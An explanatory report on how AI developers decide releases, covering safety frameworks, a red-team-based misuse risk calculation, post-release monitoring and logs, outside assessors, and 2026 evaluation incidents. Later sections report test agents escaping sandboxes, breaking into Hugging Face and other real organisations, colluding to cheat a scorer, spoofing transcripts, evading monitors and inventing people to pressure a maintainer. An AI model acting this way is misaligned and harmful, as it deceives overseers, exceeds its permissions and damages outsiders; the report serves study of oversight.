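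In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of that rating, OpenAI used classifiers to detect dangerous biology questions and took action against accounts that kept asking them. In February 2026, OpenAI gave its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating in cybersecurity. The safeguards again included automated monitoring, but also vetted access for security professionals. Vetting helps because a classifier often can't distinguish attackers from defenders when both are looking for the same bug.

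In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model for which OpenAI concluded it could not rule out capabilities at its Critical level, in this case cyber capabilities. OpenAI's first changes were internal. It extended its monitoring from training and evaluation runs to every use of Astra with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also required its strictest security for any work involving Astra, and many research jobs stayed on hold until they met that standard. The test result was not the only cause of these changes, because OpenAI had begun tightening security on its research systems in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

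OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1, according to *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. To address the danger, OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. The system card concludes that the model has reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new ones. The scheme in the February report calls for classifiers and access controls once a model reaches CB-1. Until it reaches CB-2, the only further requirement is continued testing.

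Anthropic writes these thresholds itself, and in May 2026 it revised its definition of the threshold for new weapons to fit the threat better. The revision may well be an improvement, but it makes judgements from before and after the change harder for outsiders to compare.

### Who decides?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger safeguards, but the company's leadership decides. A safety committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the 2025 framework remained the foundation of its approach, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company planned to change it.

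Part of that change appeared in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear when it is required to do so.

The consequences of inadequate safeguards at OpenAI are less definite than the two levels suggest. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise.

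At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan. Company bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two arguments that could justify a release. One is that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, and the other is that it has the capability but the mitigations are good enough.

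Anthropic's management makes its own release decisions too. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, gained the power to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers.

In all three companies, the people who decide on a release work for the company that wants to make it, and the more independent bodies mostly review what they have done. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and complained that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blamed the culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

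### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule was to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a developer that stops alone may fall behind, which Anthropic believes would be bad for safety. Anthropic now presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for preventing the theft of model weights, but it did not lower any of its existing protections.

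In exchange, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency. It publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report on all its models, including those that only its staff use. Each report estimates the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause, and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. These estimates can differ widely. If three rivals sell models with the same dangerous capability, Anthropic's release adds little risk, even though the total risk may be unacceptable.

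Under its old policy, Anthropic had promised to stop if tests showed that a new model had reached a threshold and red-teamers kept breaking its safeguards. Now it assesses the risk and decides whether the benefits outweigh it. The February report did this for the company as a whole and concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept Anthropic able to do various beneficial things.

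The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the text had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the author accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objects that employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and that making it conditional is a massive change. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the loss of hard barriers but credits the company for giving them up openly instead of quietly breaking them.

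Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It later delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But outsiders can no longer know in advance which finding would oblige the company to slow down, as they could, at least on paper, under the old policy.

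### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

With fewer fixed rules, more depends on how well a developer can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Other industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI and Redwood Research, worked through an example in which a developer's model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards against misuse. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm added by the model below a set limit.

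Experts first write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would make during an attack. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. They can rephrase the requests, split them up, take them in any order and buy jailbreaks on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they got answered for the time they spent on evasion.

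Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. A second team measures how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account. Whenever the system would have banned a red-teamer, it lets them continue but adds that time to their total.

The next task is to work out how many attackers would put up with the delay. The example considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The expected harm per year is

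*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

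Experts estimate the chance of success without the model, and with an unprotected model, from threat modelling and capability tests. The red-team results then give the chance with safeguards:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number an attacker would make per day with an unprotected model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. This means an attacker gets as far as they would with an unprotected model but takes longer.

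This example of the calculation uses invented numbers. An attacker makes three requests a day, and the red team finds that evading the safeguards adds two days for each day's requests, so work that took 30 days now takes 90. Suppose 60% of attackers give up after 30 days, 30% after 90 and 10% after 180.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
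|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.31% | 2.8% | 0.62% |

With 10 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected toll is 31 deaths a year without the model, 280 with the unprotected model and 62 with the protected one. The model therefore adds 249 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 31 with them. If the developer's limit is 50 added deaths a year, it can release the protected model. The safeguards work because most attackers give up before they get far enough to succeed, although success is still possible.

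The red team keeps working after release, since many more people can now look for jailbreaks and share them. Suppose it finds a method that cuts the extra time needed to evade the safeguards from two days to one. The three groups' chances of success rise to, say, 0.4%, 1.5% and 4%, and the average rises to 1.09%. The model now adds 78 deaths a year, which is over the limit, so the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

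Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this response, a figure they call arbitrary. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their attempts, so a one-month response was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone with a jailbreak could cause in a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

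### Testing the argument at its weakest points

Nobody knows how many people will try to build a weapon next year. In the invented example, 20 attempts instead of 10 would double the added harm from 31 deaths to 62, and the developer would decide not to release the model. Doubling the estimate of damage would have the same effect. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

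The safeguards in the example remove about 88% of the harm the model would otherwise add, whether there are 10 attempts or 10,000. A developer can therefore use the method to compare two sets of safeguards even if it has little idea how many attackers there are. The percentage doesn't show whether the remaining harm is below a fixed limit.

The model also holds the number of attempts fixed. A widely shared jailbreak might attract people who would never have tried otherwise, which would make the risk rise faster than in the simulation.

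The accuracy of the estimated evasion time depends on the red team. The example developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. Novices should then do worse than the testers. But in February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, novices won't need a red-teamer's skill. Another AISI case study, from November, shows that the attack method used in a test can make monitors look more reliable than they are.

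A universal jailbreak also changes the shape of the curve, because the attacker loses time only once. The paper's hypothetical attackers lose two days for every day of requests, month after month. The best attack on Anthropic's newer classifiers took 30 hours to find. An attacker who found a similar one would lose about four working days and could then use it for every later request until the developer noticed. Most of the protection against this kind of attack would have to come from quick repairs and account bans. The example developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, so a real developer that took weeks could not rely on the paper's conclusion.

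Threats that nobody modelled are harder to deal with because they don't appear in the calculation. Based on the opinions of experts who have seen the capability tests, the safety case assumes that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route. It leaves out well-funded groups. It also leaves out models that cause harm on their own initiative, on the grounds that the example assistant isn't capable of it.

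OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how such a gap can arise. The company had focused its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, internal use and training runs for its most advanced models, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a more precise estimate of the risks OpenAI had already listed would not have helped.

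### Safety cases before training continues

The misuse example concerns a finished product, but a model that can use tools may do damage before it has any customers, so OpenAI wants the argument to start earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a future goal and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

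*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not release. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. They should also measure how often a model recognises a test, and decide in advance what level would block further progress. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, so that they find gaps before the model does. A monitor should be able to alert someone on call and pause a run automatically.

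Measuring how often a model recognises that it is being tested is useful even if the developer never halts training over the result, because a developer that knows its alignment tests have become unreliable can rely more on isolation and monitoring.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the plan but doubts that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced model. It calls for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and he would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well. He is uneasy about any method that relies on listing risks. He also wants a developer to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems a sensible addition, since a blocked attempt shows that the safeguard worked once but also that the model was willing to try.

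By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It had also decided not to release one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. That month, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

One of the four, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It plans to test four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to do so, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case needs claims like these, and here someone other than the developer will check them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports,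 but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the organisations chosen but argues that they are getting less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

On December 1, InfoCom reported a broader proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for common standards requiring every developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable.

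OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number, but it provides little direct evidence of whether a model can break into a computer or help to make a weapon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations. It has not settled who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

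## What evidence do monitoring and logs add after release?

The evidence behind a release decision starts to lose value once people use the system. Suppose the company tested its payments agent in January. By June, the provider has replaced the underlying model, a manager has connected the agent to the refunds system, suppliers have begun sending invoices as photographs, and fraudsters have learned which stories work. The January results now describe a system the company no longer runs.

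*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that much of what matters about an AI system's behaviour appears only after deployment. A benchmark usually tests a model alone, while customers use it within a larger system of data sources, other models and software. People also adapt to what the system produces and find uses its makers didn't plan for, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep estimating the risk that a deployed system breaks a stated rule, and to report how uncertain the estimate is.

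Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, treat being up to date as a property of evidence, which they call temporal validity. They propose this rule for an organisation that has to decide whether to deploy a system or keep it running:

take decision *D* ⇔ Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*)

Here *E* is the available evidence, and Conf(*D* | *E*) measures how well it supports the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisation should set the required level, τ(*D*), in advance, and set it higher when mistakes are more serious. Say the company requires 0.9 before it lets the agent pay unattended. The January tests supported 0.95, but changes since then have lowered that to 0.7. Even if the agent has done nothing wrong, the company should test it again, add controls or go back to approving payments by hand. The hard part is choosing how to calculate the number, which Srivastava and Sah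 leave to each organisation.

How long evidence stays valid depends on what changes in the system. A new model version can immediately make a year of results doubtful, while a test of a spending cap may remain valid for as long as nobody changes the cap's code or the records it reads.

An organisation's ability to renew its evidence later depends on what it records from the start. In Srivastava and Sah's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs every case where a doctor overrides it, and monitors it for drift. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to keep using the model, because the second never collected the data that would show what difference the model makes.

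### From a log entry to a new test

After release, the company can update its evidence using the agent's actual work. It first logs every payment the agent proposes, along with the records the gate checked, the versions of the model and the rules, the gate's decision, and whether the payment went through.

Reviewers then check a sample, which has to include payments the gate allowed, because any violations it missed are among them. Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 payments in a month and the gate blocks 400. Reviewers go through all 400 and find that 150 broke the policy and 250 didn't. They also check a random 2,000 of the 99,600 allowed payments and find two violations. The estimates are:

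missed violations ≈ (2 / 2,000) × 99,600 ≈ 100

miss rate ≈ 100 / (100 + 150) = 40%

false-block rate ≈ 250 / (250 + 99,500) ≈ 0.25%

A company that reviewed only the blocked payments would have seen 150 violations stopped and no sign of the other 100. But the estimate of 100 is based on only two violations. Its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 360, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 71%. Reviewers can narrow the range by checking more allowed payments. They can also check a larger share of the risky ones, such as first payments to a new account, as long as they correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

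Testers can turn each miss into a test. If the gate allowed a payment to an account whose name differed by one letter from an approved supplier's, a tester can write 50 cases with similar names. Some should be legitimate payments, such as one to a supplier that has changed its name, so that a fix that blocks too much also fails. Similarly, when OpenAI identifies a new kind of failure in its models, it often writes a fixed set of tasks around it and tracks the results across later models. Some of its tests for GPT-6.2 measure whether agents get around an explicit denial, hide an obstacle that kept them from finishing a task, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

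The company then has to adjust the safeguard. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that corrections to a system in use are urgent, which rules out retraining the whole model. The company can change a gate the same day, for instance to compare account numbers instead of names. The old error rates don't apply to the changed gate, so the company should rerun all the tests, including those the old version passed.

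The company should also write down when it will retest. Sensible triggers include a new model version, a new tool, an estimated miss rate above a set limit, and news of a successful attack on a similar agent. A fixed retest date is also useful, in case something changes without anyone noticing.

Tests made from old failures also lose value. A model may have seen the cases in training and recognise them. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. An agent that passes every such test may also still fall for a new trick.

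### What a log can prove

If the software writes each record as the gate acts, and nobody can alter it afterwards, the log can prove that a particular version of a rule blocked a particular payment at 14:02 on Tuesday. It can also prove which manager approved a payment that went out.

A log can't prove that the rule was right. A perfect log of the baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues tested would have recorded 42 blocks without revealing that 40 of them were mistakes. A log also doesn't identify violations that nobody detected. A payment to an unrecognised fraudster looks like any other allowed payment, and a payment that bypassed the gate may not appear at all.

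People can also disagree about what complete records show. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending across groups. A later auditing tool supported both claims, because the two sides had used different definitions of fairness.

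Many logs may lack the facts an investigator needs after an agent does something harmful, such as who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and on what grounds. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested methods of judging whether records still contained these facts, using 64 synthetic cases with records degraded in various ways. Methods that checked only whether a trace of the agent's actions existed overstated the evidence in 75% of cases. Solozobov's own method, which checks each fact separately, never overstated it, but its average accuracy was only 56%. Since one researcher wrote the cases and the rules for labelling them, the 75% isn't an estimate of how often real companies make this mistake.

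Solozobov suggests a commercial reason why records lack detail. Customers can see an approval button before they buy, but a record detailed enough to reconstruct an approval is valuable mainly after something has gone wrong.

### Testing the monitors

A large AI company produces far more logs than people can read, so it uses models to review them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Probes first check the agent's internal activity and flag possible problems, but they raise many false alarms. A model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. In sensitive work, a final automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario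 TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

OpenAI also sends the second layer, a reviewing model, a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Each violation found in this sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity, so OpenAI can estimate how many the probes miss. The estimate excludes violations that the reviewing model also misses. The most advanced training runs and the company's internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

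OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes three ways of testing this system: running it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming. In some tests, advanced AI agents tried to evade or disable the monitors, according to Kumari.

In one test, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

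A human team could do a lot in 30 hours. But OpenAI had expanded the monitors after the incident and knew what the monitors needed to find, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay result also depends on the monitors running, and in July they weren't running on the evaluations in which the incident began.

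A real incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, during the run. This one success doesn't show how often the monitors miss escapes, because OpenAI can't count the ones it never detected.

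METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to look for weaknesses in its AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They examined the system as it stood on or before July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

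How well a monitor works also depends on the model it watches. A model that writes out its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out of its reasoning. During training and before deployment, OpenAI therefore measures how reliably monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour. If a new model does worse on this measure, a month without alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for the old model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

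### Tests built from real use

Ordinary users run into failures that no tester thought of, but these are hard to find among a huge number of conversations. OpenAI has tried having AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's tone got worse, then consider whether misaligned behavior by ChatGPT might explain the change. Conversations in which the tone worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a problem.

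Doubling the yield is a useful but modest gain. If 1% of other conversations contained a problem, reviewers would find problems in about 20 of every 1,000 conversations with a worsening tone, compared with 10 of every 1,000 others, and the remaining 980 would have none. The method will also tend to miss failures that users like, such as flattery or a confident wrong answer. OpenAI uses the change in mood only to guide the search and not as a training target, which seems wise because a model trained to keep people cheerful could learn to flatter them.

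Conversations can also be used as tests themselves. OpenAI, for example, replays de-identified conversations before a release. For coding agents, another model imitates the software tools, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original tool calls, so the agent can get a plausible reply even if it acts differently than in the original. Replays let developers compare models on the same real tasks, which is hard with live monitoring because the users and tasks keep changing.

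Testers can also use replays to study what an agent would have done if a gate hadn't blocked its action, which the log doesn't show. Simulated tools let the agent continue without touching a real system.

### What outside assessors can examine and publish

People outside a company usually have to take its word for what its monitors detect. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to support its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organizations will have access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, staff, and versions of models saved during training, depending on the assessment.

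Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI testing whether its models could secretly work against their developers. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, to help find and correct unwanted behaviour. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

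These first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use, so they may add little about how customers' agents behave.

thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation of what it may publish. Apollo will write two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and detection, and will list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI has evidence removed on the grounds that it is confidential, Apollo can explain how the removal affects the conclusion that the evidence supported. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

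METR and Redwood had less freedom to disclose their findings after their summer review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

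Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams. It also reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

How much these limits matter depends on what an assessor wants to learn. Testing whether a monitor detects a certain attack mostly requires the monitor and the model, while conversations with staff who can speak freely are probably more useful for learning what the company has overlooked.

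METR has also tried a company assessment designed to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released, which suits evidence that goes out of date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers again decided which non-public information the report could include.

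### What monitoring leaves out

Privacy limits which conversations a company can study. OpenAI's search for changes in mood covered only users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. People who discuss an illness or a legal problem may be more likely to refuse that permission, and failures in their conversations would then be under-represented. Removing personal details protects users but can also remove information that explains what went wrong.

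Companies also choose which failures to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports and a process for tracking, investigating and publishing cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be published, but technical staff make the decision. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, and warned that the individual reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

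If OpenAI publishes twice as many cases next year, readers won't know whether its models have become worse or its reporting has improved. Readers also need to know how many runs a count came from. In one of the six cases, OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, which would be much more alarming in 100 runs than in 10 million.

Review also takes a lot of time. If a reviewer needs three minutes per payment, checking the monthly sample of 2,000 allowed payments takes 100 hours. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

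The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't do any of this monitoring when people run the model on their own computers. It doesn't receive their conversations, so it can't sample them or estimate how often the model causes harm. It also can't force a repaired safeguard onto copies people already have. A company that runs such a model can keep its own logs, and outside researchers can test the model without asking permission. But someone who downloads it to write malware has no reason to keep logs for others to inspect. Tests before release therefore matter more for these models, even though a user can make the results out of date by training the model further.

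## Do evaluations need runtime safeguards of their own?

Tests before release usually run without the safeguards that later protect the public. To find out whether a model can break into a computer, testers switch off the classifiers that would block the attempt, give the model tools and plenty of time, and sometimes connect it to the internet. Anthropic accepts in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained.

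Hacking tests are especially likely to bring out dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that they favour models that persist and find creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Behaviour that occurs once in 20,000 runs will probably appear in a large test but not in a small one.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real outsiders.

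### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off its production classifiers, and the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. But they could all fetch software through a shared internal service that had flaws nobody knew about. By July 8 the agents had used the service to reach the internet.

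The agents were looking for a way to score well and inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks, so they broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code in 41 worker processes on its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also misused an application and an account that belonged to customers of two other companies.

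Hugging Face caught the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI connected the two incidents on July 20, when it found credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack.

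About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, according to Greenblatt's summary of the outside investigation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says the tampering it observed never affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Those logs may be separate from the spoofed transcripts, but a tester clearly needs some record that the agent can't write to.

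OpenAI had received warnings. In May, agents in training runs had used the same service to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On June 27, a security tool flagged ExploitGym agents probing the research network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

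Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026).

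### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs were exercises built by Irregular, an outside company, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to escape from anything to get online. Neither company had checked the connection properly, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the usual classifiers were off.

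In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of data. According to Anthropic's later alignment assessment, the model also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, to enter that company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic published its findings on July 30, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

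The review had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

### The UK institute's open internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it too. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs using seven models, with the developers' classifiers turned off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

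Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

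The test lacked a monitor built to watch it live and a clear instruction about what the agents could do online, but no sandbox failed. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

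### Faults in the model and faults in the test

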